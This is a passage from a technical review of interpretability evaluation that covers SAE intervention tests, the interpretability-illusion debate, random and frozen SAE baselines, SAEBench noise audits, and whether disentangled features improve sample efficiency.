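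The edit should also keep the activation within its normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some published experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. A model's response to such a value may reveal little about its normal behavior. Swapping is safer, since each latent gets a value that occurs on a real input, but the combination of values can still be abnormal. For example, if normal activations fill a circle of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common techniques moved activations away from their normal distribution, including simply replacing them with an SAE's reconstruction.

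It is also necessary to check behaviour that the edit isn't supposed to affect. SAEBench includes a test of whether fixing selected latents at negative values makes a model forget dangerous biology. The test counts only settings that keep accuracy above 99 per cent on questions the model could already answer reliably about unrelated subjects, such as US history and geography. Without this condition, the most destructive edit would score best. But because SAE latents are normally zero or positive, even a successful edit is better evidence that the latents can control the model than that the model uses them in the same way.

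Finally, the test should compare the edit with a random edit of the same size. The size is the length of the vector that the edit adds, |zᵢ′ − zᵢ| × ‖dᵢ‖. Suppose ablating some "biology" latents lowers a model's accuracy on biology questions from 60 to 40 per cent. If subtracting a random vector of the same length lowers accuracy to 42 per cent, most of the drop is general damage, not evidence that the model uses those latents for biology. A random vector can be too easy a comparison, because much of it may lie in directions that don't affect later layers. An equally large edit to an unrelated latent is a stricter comparison. TPP does something similar by comparing the damage across classes, but the scoring rules for RAVEL and SCR include no random edit.

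### The right answer by the wrong route

An edit can have exactly the predicted effect and still mislead. In the three-value network, h₂ is zero for every input, but the output would change if something made it nonzero. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction *dormant* and call h₁ *disconnected*, because the output never depends on it. They swap an activation's component along a direction v of length 1 using

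h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h)v

Let the original input be 1 and the source input 5, so that h = (1, 0, 1) and h_source = (5, 0, 5). Swapping along h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂, gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The second swap changes the output by moving part of the difference in h₁ between the two inputs into h₂, which the network otherwise never uses. A researcher who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that v carries the input's value.

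The researchers found what they believe is the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the indirect object identification task with Mary and John. They searched one layer's neurons for a direction whose swap would make the model choose the wrong name. Swapping along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. But swapping all the layer's neurons slightly strengthened that preference, so one direction seemed to have more effect than the whole layer. When they used only the component of the direction that can affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. Such a layer can contain many disconnected directions because the network compresses its 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers and ignores at least 2,304 dimensions. By contrast, a direction in the model's main activation vector passed the same check, with removal of the disconnected component lowering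 its effect from 140.7 per cent to 127.5 per cent.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check would also reject correct explanations. In the small network, the part of the h₃ direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this shorter vector in the swap formula gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so even the genuine direction seems to fail the check.

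This result depends on the vector's length. When rescaled to length 1, as the swap formula requires, the vector restores the output to 5. (Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the arithmetic doesn't support this.) The readable part of the misleading direction points the same way and also gives 5, so the check doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. The example therefore doesn't show that the check rejects good directions, but it does show that passing the check isn't always evidence that a direction is good.

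Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. Swapping along the suspect direction changed the model's final answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the network share this job, so one part that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. The two groups also disagree about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues see these directions as facts about how networks represent information, and note that the same computation can have more than one valid description. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, where rotating the hidden values exchanges the roles of the genuine and misleading directions. They find it less plausible for a large model, where the rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

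In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. These pathways are inactive on every test prompt, but an edit can activate them. The researchers then switched the pathways off to see whether a successful edit had depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, matching verbs to subjects and choosing "he" or "she".

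On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest normal activation was a poor way to detect edits that succeeded by the wrong route. Its AUC was 0.21 to 0.46, where guessing would give 0.5, because these edits tended to be closer to normal activations than the edits that succeeded by the proper route. So a normal-looking activation at the point of the edit does not show that the rest of the network is working normally.

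Liu and Chen's own test restricts each neuron in later layers to the range seen on ordinary inputs that lead to the same answer, and measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges (AUC of 0.82 to 1.00). When only the combination of neuron values was abnormal, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

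Methods that search for effective directions are especially likely to find hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, when the search ran on a model with planted pathways of the easily detected kinds, those pathways produced most of the effect in 81 to 100 per cent of the successful searches. SAE directions are probably less vulnerable, because training does not reward them for changing the output. But choosing latents with a trained mask, as SAEBench does for RAVEL, brings back some of that reward.

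Planting pathways does not show how common they are naturally. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits showed signs of relying on abnormal activity in individual neurons. This suggests that ordinary edits to those models rarely rely on such activity, although the test would have missed many pathways that keep each neuron within its normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, a search that could not use the genuine direction still succeeded on the verb task, and about 30 per cent of those successes looked suspicious.

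### How many interpretable latents have the predicted effect

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the interpretability and steerability of all 65,536 latents of an SAE trained on CLIP, a vision model. An automated tool gave each latent the best-fitting label from a list of 1,197 visual concepts, and the strength of the fit was its interpretability score. To measure steerability, the researchers showed a plain white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images using CLIP's representations. They fixed one latent at a chosen value, asked for a one-word description of the image, and compared the answer's meaning with the latent's label, which served as a prediction of the edit's effect.

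They counted a score as high if it was above the average for all latents:

| | High steerability | Low steerability |
|---|---|---|
| High interpretability | 12,348 (18.8%) | 13,022 (19.9%) |
| Low interpretability | 16,403 (25.0%) | 23,763 (36.3%) |

Of the interpretable latents, 49 per cent were steerable, compared with 41 per cent of the others. If the two properties were unrelated, about 17 per cent of all latents would have both, close to the 18.8 per cent observed. Latents with good labels were therefore only slightly more likely to have the effect expected from their labels.

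The percentages depend on the cutoff, and a stricter standard than "above average" would leave fewer latents in the top left cell. Some of the failures may also come from the test. A latent that the automated tool labelled wrongly could steer LLaVA well towards its real concept and still score badly. A white image is also an unusual input, and a latent that modifies objects, such as one for stripes, may have little to act on. The main count covers a single vision SAE, so the proportions may be different for language models, although the same mismatch occurs there, as with Arad and colleagues' "primary" and "hair" latents.

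Kulkarni and colleagues responded by removing the latents with the lowest combined scores and training new ones for concepts chosen in advance. This raised interpretability by an average of 32.1 per cent and steerability by 14.5 per cent across several models and measures. Discarding the worst latents should have brought some improvement, but the new latents also addressed a gap in the original dictionary. That dictionary was large and its training images came from ImageNet, yet it had no latent for 27 to 45 per cent of the concepts in two lists based on ImageNet.

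## Comparing scores with random features and measurement noise

Probing, automated interpretation and interventions all produce scores. A score supports a set of features only to the extent that it exceeds what meaningless features would score on the same test. These meaningless features are called a *null baseline*, and they often score well above zero. Guessing gets 0.5 on a balanced yes-or-no test, and random features can do much better. The difference must also be larger than the variation between repeated measurements.

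### Luck in a large dictionary

Suppose a researcher has ten texts, five of them in French, and looks for a latent that fires on exactly those five. A latent that fires at random on half of all inputs will do this with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A perfect result would be impressive if the researcher had tested only one latent, but in a dictionary of 73,728 such latents, about 72 would label all ten texts correctly.

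More examples reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 100 balanced texts, the best of the 73,728 latents would still classify about 71 correctly by chance. The same latent would classify only about half of new texts correctly. SAEBench measures probe accuracy on new texts, so such luck cannot explain high probing scores.

Random latents can have real correlations with a concept. French and English texts produce different activations, so almost any direction separates them slightly. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.1 with the direction that separates them best. A latent that uses this direction will do somewhat better than guessing on every new set of texts, although it doesn't represent French. Researchers can detect this chance correlation only by comparing the latent's score with the scores of random features.

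*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* uses a statistical method called *knockoffs* to limit lucky finds. For each latent, the method generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents, without using the labels. A classifier then predicts the label from the latents and their copies together, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. The statistic for latent j is

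Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where βⱼ is the classifier's weight on the latent and β̃ⱼ its weight on the copy. If the latent adds no information about the label, it is interchangeable with its copy, so Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W ≤ −t therefore estimates how many useless latents have W ≥ t. The selection rule takes the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

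and selects every latent with W ≥ t. This keeps the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of useless latents among those selected, at or below q.

The experiment used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and the 512 latents with the highest average activation from an SAE with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-70M. With q set to 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the rule selected 129 latents. At most 11 latents could have had a W of −0.158 or lower, because (11 + 1)/129 is 9.3 per cent and (12 + 1)/129 is just over 10 per cent.

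The guarantee depends on the copies having the right distribution. The method generates them as if latents were normally distributed, but SAE latents are never negative and usually zero, so the true error rate could be above 10 per cent. The paper also concludes that the other 75 per cent of the latents carry no relevant signal. This doesn't follow, because the rule can miss an informative latent if the sample is too small or another latent carries the same information. "Real" here only means informative about the label. A latent that reads a random direction can also be informative, so it could pass this test even if the statistics are correct.

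### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built null baselines by keeping part of an SAE at its random starting values and training the rest as usual. They used three versions:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions stay random, and the encoder learns when to activate them.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the directions that trigger the latents stay random. Training sets only the activation threshold and the dictionary.
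- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The researchers trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text. The activations came from two layers of Gemma-2-2B, where the SAEs had 73,728 latents, and one layer of Llama-3-8B, where they had 131,072. The researchers compared the baselines with the ordinary SAEs on explained variance, automated descriptions of 200 latents, probing with the single best latent, and editing facts with RAVEL.

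The main results are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing. Some baseline latents also looked convincing to a human reader, with descriptions such as future events and deadlines, or words for kindness. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgement on SAEs.

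The headline figures use whichever baseline did best on each test. The full results for the same layer and type of SAE are less even:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

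No baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did much worse at reconstruction and editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but only 0.66 on probing. The random directions of the frozen decoder in the table also partly reflect the data, because the researchers drew them to match the covariance of real activations. When they drew the directions evenly from the whole space, explained variance fell to 0.43.

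### How much the baselines could still learn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder cannot have learned the model's features. They calculate a chance below 1 in 10³¹⁵ that any of its 73,728 starting directions has a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature. They therefore attribute its performance to tiny adjustments of random directions.

But a cosine of 0.8, or an angle of 37 degrees, still leaves each direction of length 1 with a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 that training can set freely. This is nearly 30 times the overlap expected by chance, since two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.021. A latent that starts out unrelated to the "France" feature could therefore end up with a cosine of 0.6 with it. Amplifying this latent would add a substantial amount of "France", along with a random vector that might have little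 effect on later layers.

This makes the soft-frozen decoder a partly trained SAE, so its good editing score is weak evidence that random features can edit a model. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which leaves a free component of 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.68, but that drop could be noise because scores varied by about 0.04 between seeds. The fully frozen decoder's drop to 0.55 was statistically significant.

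The frozen decoder has a different limitation, because its encoder can learn freely. Probing and automated descriptions depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Chanin showed this by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder, so that each latent received another latent's direction. The scores for probing with five latents (0.86) and for descriptions (0.79) were essentially unchanged, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A frozen decoder is therefore a reasonable null baseline for reconstruction and editing, but the baseline for probing and descriptions needs a frozen encoder.

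The frozen encoder did clearly worse on both tests. Only about 30 per cent of its latents had a description score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The frozen encoder's probing score was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing, so its random triggers achieved over 60 per cent of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

Chanin also tested an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, setting its threshold to match a trained SAE's L0. The trained SAE scored clearly higher on all three measures: 0.86 against 0.74 for probing with five latents, 0.79 against 0.69 for descriptions, and 0.70 against 0.29 for RAVEL. Without that comparison, however, someone might take the random SAE's 0.74 for a modest success.

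At the other layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, none of the SAEs seems to have edited the model well. An edit that does nothing would ideally score 0.5 on RAVEL. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 for editing and the baselines about 0.49 to 0.51. In Llama, the trained SAE scored 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. These results therefore do not show that random features work as well as trained ones.

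Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a frozen version, with three seeds each. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Three seeds are too few to treat the remaining comparisons as ties. The experiments show that raw scores greatly overstate what training contributes, especially for probing, but not that it contributes nothing. The researchers recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train all three baselines, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap on each test separately.

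### Networks that have learned nothing

The frozen SAEs still received activations from a trained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary SAEs on networks with random weights. Features found in these networks cannot result from anything the networks learned.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens. In some networks, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In others, they randomised everything except the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. They also used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so the same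 token no longer had a consistent representation.

The researchers then used the fuzzing test to score automated descriptions of 100 latents per SAE. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Trained and random networks often had similar reconstruction scores too.

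The control helps explain how a random network can get such high scores. If every occurrence of "Paris" starts from the same vector, its activations can remain recognisable after many layers of random processing. An SAE can then learn a latent for "Paris", and a description that mentions this word will correctly predict when the latent fires. The pattern comes from the text, and the network only preserves it. Heap and colleagues also considered whether random networks strengthen or even create sparse structure. They used small artificial examples to show that both explanations are plausible, and left the question open.

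The latents differed more than their scores did. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires only on "Paris" has an entropy of zero, and one whose activation is spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, average entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks, it was usually lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. High entropy alone does not show abstraction, though, because the control's latents also had high entropy and nobody could describe them.

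A high description score therefore shows that a latent follows a recognisable pattern in the text, but not that the model learned it. The SAE is still right about the random network, which has a distinctive activation for "Paris". Trained networks may still contain features that represent more than single words.

By contrast, SAEs captured far more of the chess board from a trained model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful concepts in board games may not be rare the way words and their meanings are. Another likely reason is that the network must work out a knight's position from a series of moves, whereas it can read the word "Paris" directly from its input. Tests of properties that the network must compute should therefore separate trained networks from random ones better than tests of properties present in single words.

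### SAEBench and repeated measurements

Scores usually differ less between two trained SAEs than between a trained and a random one, so measurement noise matters more when comparing trained SAEs. Researchers often make these comparisons with SAEBench, which combines eight tests: reconstruction, automated descriptions, probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and the removal of dangerous knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues applied it to more than 200 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with up to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

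Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on other measures. At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests, although their reconstructions were worse than those of TopK and BatchTopK. Many scores also change with L0, so they advise comparing SAEs over a range of L0 values. In a comparison at only one L0, an effect of sparsity could look like an advantage of the design.

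Chanin audited five of these tests (automated descriptions, probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP), along with a newer version of probing that uses 113 tasks instead of five. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. Any difference between the five scores had to come from the test. If their standard deviation is s, the gap between two SAEs that a researcher has each tested once is reliable, at the usual 95 per cent level, only if it exceeds

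2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The 2.78 is larger than the familiar 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

His second check was the comparison of 35 SAEs' scores with their recovery of the known features in SynthSAEBench. The third followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. It compared the spread between the SAEs' average scores with the fluctuations in each one's score from one stage of training to the next. A ratio of 1 means that the differences between SAEs are no larger than the fluctuations. For SCR and TPP, the number of latents is the number that the test switches off:

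| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable gap | Correlation with true recovery | Spread between SAEs / fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 tasks, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | not tested | 5.4–6.6 |
| Probing, 5 tasks, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.70 | 4.2 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | not testable | 2.6 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 | not testable | 1.8 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 | 3.5–3.9 |
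| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 | 1.5 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 | 1.1–1.6 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 | 1.1–1.6 |

The ranges in the last column cover several settings of the same test. RAVEL, like automated descriptions, has no version for artificial data because it involves editing a real language model.

By this standard, the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in the frozen SAE experiments would be too small to detect with one run of the five-task probing test. The gap between 0.87 and 0.90 for descriptions is also doubtful. It came from single runs on 200 latents, and when Chanin repeated that test on one SAE with the same number of latents, the standard deviation was 0.010. Two runs on the same SAE would then typically differ by about 0.014, and sometimes by twice that. Imprecise tests may therefore explain part of the apparent match between trained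 and frozen SAEs.

SCR and TPP failed the audit. Chanin built an SAE directly from the true features, with perfect activations, yet it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR with ten latents. TPP scores with ten latents were unrelated to how well an SAE had recovered the true features. They correlated better with SAE quality (0.42) when the test used features that the SAE had no room to represent, which suggests that TPP measures something other than what it was designed to measure.

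Both scores could also fall during training. TPP declined in all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were switched off, and SCR with ten latents declined in both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin treats this as a clear sign of a bad test. That assumes further training improves the features, which nobody can check directly in Gemma. In principle, a score could fall because the features got worse, for example if absorption increased as the SAE learned to use fewer latents. The low score for the perfect SAE is stronger evidence of a bad test because it does not need this assumption.

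A test can also pass the comparison with random features and still rank trained SAEs badly. With ten latents, a trained SAE scored 0.21 on SCR and a fully random one scored zero, which separated them much more clearly than probing did. Probing has a high random baseline, but it agreed better than SCR with the true features in the artificial data. It also reached a ceiling there, since with 16 latents almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, although the average cosine between their dictionaries and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

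The hardest check compared SAEs that were nearly the same. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. A different variant won with each seed on SCR with ten latents, TPP with ten latents, and the five-task probing test with one latent. This could easily happen by chance with so few runs, but a separate analysis of the variation found a reliable difference between the variants on only seven of 34 measures. These were RAVEL, two settings of the 113-task probing test, and four basic training measures, including reconstruction error. Reconstruction error ranked the variants the same way with every seed, but in artificial data it can be lower for a dictionary of mixed features than for the correct one.

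## Whether disentangled features let a model learn from less data

Features may not help a model learn even when they are real and correctly described. Researchers who work on disentangled representations have long expected them to help. If one latent gives a shape's size and another gives its position, a classifier that recognises large shapes should need only a few labelled examples to find the right latent.

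### What a fair test holds constant

Concept-aligned features help as an inductive bias if a learner using them reaches a given accuracy on some set of tasks from fewer examples than it would need with another representation of the same inputs. Several other factors can also reduce the number of examples needed, so a test has to control for them.

The two representations should contain the same information. If one of them leaves out the size of the shape, no number of examples will help the classifier recognise large shapes. The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ from the earlier example make a good comparison, because size and position can be calculated from them exactly.

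Both learners should also use the same amount of computation, including what was used to produce the features. A classifier that uses features from an encoder already trained on half a million unlabelled images has an advantage over a classifier that starts from raw pixels, whether or not the encoder's latents match any concepts.

Finally, the features may help because of their structure rather than their meaning. Suppose each image shows a shape in one of ten sizes and one of ten positions, with all 100 combinations equally common. An aligned code has two digits, one for size and one for position. A researcher can scramble it by assigning the 100 two-digit codes to the 100 combinations at random. The new code still has two independent digits and identifies the size and position of every shape, but neither digit tracks either property. If a learner does equally well with the scrambled code,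 its success does not depend on each digit representing size or position.

### Why the choice of latents could matter

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) gives a mathematical reason to expect disentangled features to reduce the data a model needs. Suppose a representation has d latents and the label depends on only k of them. A learner that favours sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero, needs a number of examples that grows roughly as k log d. (Ng's theorem is a little looser, multiplying log d by a polynomial in k and other quantities.) A rotationally invariant learner may need a number that grows linearly with d.

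For k = 3 and d = 1,000, k log d is 3 × 6.9, or about 21, compared with 1,000. Both figures leave out constants, so they show how the number of examples needed grows with the number of latents, not how many are needed. Doubling the number of latents adds about two to the first figure and 1,000 to the second.

A learner is *rotationally invariant* if rotating all its training and test inputs in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. A classifier that uses only size has weights (1, 0) when its inputs are size and position, and (0.71, 0.71) when they are u₁ and u₂. The sum of the squared weights is 1 in both cases, so a learner that penalises squared weights (L2 regularisation) penalises both versions equally. The sum of the absolute weights rises from 1 to 1.41, so a learner that penalises absolute weights (L1 regularisation) finds the size classifier more easily when size has its own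 latent.

Ng proved that every rotationally invariant learner has some problem with only one relevant input where the number of examples it needs is proportional to the total number of inputs. He also compared L1 and L2 penalties using 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which mattered. As inputs were added, the error stayed very low with the L1 penalty but quickly approached 50 per cent, no better than guessing, with the L2 penalty.

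The benefit therefore depends on the learner as well as the features. Decision trees that split on one input at a time can exploit aligned latents, as can logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Ng's list of rotationally invariant learners includes most support vector machines, as well as multilayer neural networks trained by backpropagation if their random starting weights favour no direction. *Independent Density Estimation* (2025) compared two learners on the same fully disentangled descriptions of objects. The learner that estimated probability densities generalised better to unseen combinations of properties than a small network with two fully connected layers.

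The benefit also depends on the task, because concept-aligned latents save examples only when the task involves few of those concepts. If the label depended on size minus position, the learner would need two of the aligned latents but only one of the rotated ones, u₁.

This dependence on tasks can help to identify the right latents. Suppose some tasks depend only on size and others only on position. Each task then needs one nonzero weight with the aligned latents, but two with u₁ and u₂. Rewarding sparsity across all the tasks therefore favors the aligned latents, even though the images alone are not enough to tell the two descriptions apart. Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under certain conditions, making the predictors for many tasks as sparse as possible forces their shared representation to be disentangled. The method needs labels for many different tasks, and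 it could not separate size from position if every task used both.

### Two studies that seemed to disagree

In 2019, two large studies tested whether disentanglement saves examples, and reached different conclusions. Francesco Locatello and Olivier Bachem worked on both.

Locatello and colleagues used the encoders from their study of unsupervised disentanglement, which turned each image into ten numbers. They trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees to recover the true factors, such as shape or position, from these numbers. For each encoder they calculated

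statistical efficiency = accuracy from 100 examples / accuracy from 10,000 examples

Efficiency is a classifier's accuracy with 100 examples divided by its accuracy with 10,000, so an encoder whose classifiers reach 0.60 and 0.80 has an efficiency of 0.75. Encoders with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. The type of learner doesn't explain this, since decision trees can exploit aligned latents.

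van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, used a harder task, modelled on the visual puzzles in IQ tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing. In every row, between one and three factors stay constant, such as the colour of the object, and the network has to choose the missing image from six candidates. The researchers trained 360 encoders without labels, and then trained ten reasoning networks on each encoder's output, or 3,600 in total.

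During the first 20,000 training steps, networks with more disentangled inputs tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strong when the researchers measured disentanglement with two scores that mainly test whether each latent depends on only one factor, and fairly weak with two that test whether each factor is confined to one latent. After 100,000 steps, accuracy no longer correlated strongly with any of the scores. Disentangled inputs had made the networks learn faster but did not clearly improve their final accuracy.

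### Why the results differed

Locatello and colleagues' classifiers had to predict one factor from one image, while the puzzles require comparing images. If colour has its own latent, two objects of the same colour have the same value for that latent even if their sizes and positions differ. If every latent mixes colour with position, all the values may differ when the positions do, and the network has to learn to separate the factors before it can compare them.

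The first task was also poorly suited to showing the reduction in training data that Ng's argument predicts. That argument concerns hundreds or thousands of mostly irrelevant latents, but these encoders had only ten. A hundred examples may be enough to learn from ten latents even if the learner is rotationally invariant.

Statistical efficiency is also a flawed measure. If an encoder discards a factor completely, its classifier can only guess that factor, with either 100 or 10,000 training examples. The two accuracies are then about equal, so their ratio is about 1, which is a perfect score even though the classifier has learned nothing. Van Steenkiste and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing accuracy directly at each stage of training.

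However, their "few-sample" stage was long. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so 20,000 steps used 640,000 puzzles. Because the networks never saw a puzzle twice, the amounts of data and computation rose together. The experiment shows faster learning, but it doesn't show whether networks with less disentangled inputs needed more puzzles or just more steps. Training both kinds of network on the same small set of puzzles until they stopped improving would separate the two explanations.

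Both studies also had to deal with differences in how much information the learned codes contained. Many of these encoders use a penalty that limits how much information the latents carry. In *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, Dittadi (2022) observed that a stronger penalty tends to encourage disentanglement but can also make an encoder drop factors that affect few pixels. Some of his models ignored a cube's rotation and reproduced the cube as a cylinder, which is roughly the average of its appearance over all rotations. A more disentangled code can therefore contain less information, which would hide any benefit of disentanglement itself.

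The opposite error is also possible. The FactorVAE score, one of the two that best predicted early accuracy on the puzzles, is computed by holding a factor fixed and checking whether the latent that varies least reveals which factor it was. A factor missing from the code is hard to detect this way, so the score partly measures whether the information is there at all. Locatello and colleagues raised this possibility for their own results, because on some datasets higher disentanglement scores went with higher accuracy but not with higher efficiency.

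Van Steenkiste and colleagues used reconstruction error to check for missing information. Most reconstructions were good, and early in training the FactorVAE score predicted accuracy much better than reconstruction error did. This check could miss a small detail like the cube's rotation, but two other results make missing information an unlikely explanation for the whole effect. The correlation with disentanglement weakened as training continued, whereas a network lacking necessary information would have remained less accurate. The FactorVAE score also predicted early accuracy among the half of the networks with the best final accuracy, which presumably had the information they needed.

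The faster learning is still a little puzzling, because Ng lists neural networks of this general kind as rotationally invariant learners. If the less disentangled codes had been simple rotations of the others, the networks should have learned from them equally fast. These codes may also have distorted the factors, for example by representing position along a curve, or the networks' training may not have been fully invariant. Rotating each encoder's latents and retraining the reasoning networks would have tested this directly. The study is good evidence that something associated with disentanglement speeds up learning, but not that the alignment of individual latents with factors is the cause.

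### Newer measurements with few labels

Some recent papers report that disentangled features reduce the data needed, but they have the same confound. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same ratio as Locatello and colleagues. On Shapes3D, a dataset of simple coloured objects in a room, its method with 100 labels reached 89.0 per cent of its accuracy with 10,000, compared with 86.3 per cent for DyGA, a competing method. The difference is small, and the ratio doesn't measure whether the two methods' codes contain the same information.

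*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a much larger gap between networks that model atoms and molecules. With 50 labelled examples, a probe for geometric information explained 29.6 per cent of the variation using activations from a network called PaiNN. A probe on another network, SchNet, explained only 26.2 per cent with 2,000 examples. The paper attributes PaiNN's need for fewer labels to its linearly disentangled representation. But SchNet may contain less geometric information, or less that a linear probe can read, in which case more labels would not have closed the gap. The result can help someone choose between the two networks, but it does not isolate the effect of disentanglement.

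### New combinations of familiar factors

A learner could also save data by generalising to combinations it has never seen, which researchers call *compositional generalisation*. For example, after training on yellow apples and green bananas, it should recognise a green apple. This matters for sample efficiency because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of factors. Six factors with ten values each have 60 values in total but a million combinations.

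In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models to name several attributes of an object at once. Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations of attributes. Accuracy usually fell as test images shared fewer attributes with the nearest training image, and no model generalised properly to attribute values that were absent from training.

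The researchers then compared an ordinary network, ResNet-18, with two designs that separate the attributes. One has a complete network for each attribute, which adds 300 to 600 per cent more parameters. The other, called an Attribute Invariant Network, has a separate first layer and a separate output for each attribute but shares everything between them, which adds at most 16 per cent. The table gives the percentage of images with unseen combinations for which the model named every attribute correctly, on four of the six datasets:

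| | I-RAVEN | MPI3D | Cars3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 11.3 | 41.6 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Separate first layers | 66.2 | 54.0 | 43.9 | 54.3 |
| Separate networks | 76.1 | 70.8 | 46.7 | 54.0 |

The second design adds few parameters, so extra parameters cannot easily explain these gains, but extra computation might explain some of them. The shared part of the network processes each attribute separately, so predicting six attributes takes about six passes through nearly the whole network. Averaging the predictions of six ordinary networks would be a fairer comparison. Even the best design predicted every attribute correctly for only about half of the images in two of the datasets.

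These designs separate the factors throughout most of the network, but separating them at only one layer seems to help much less. Earlier work by Milton Montero and others found that a model's ability to combine factors in new ways was largely independent of how disentangled its representation was, according to *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025). Those models learned their own representations, so imperfect disentanglement could explain this result.

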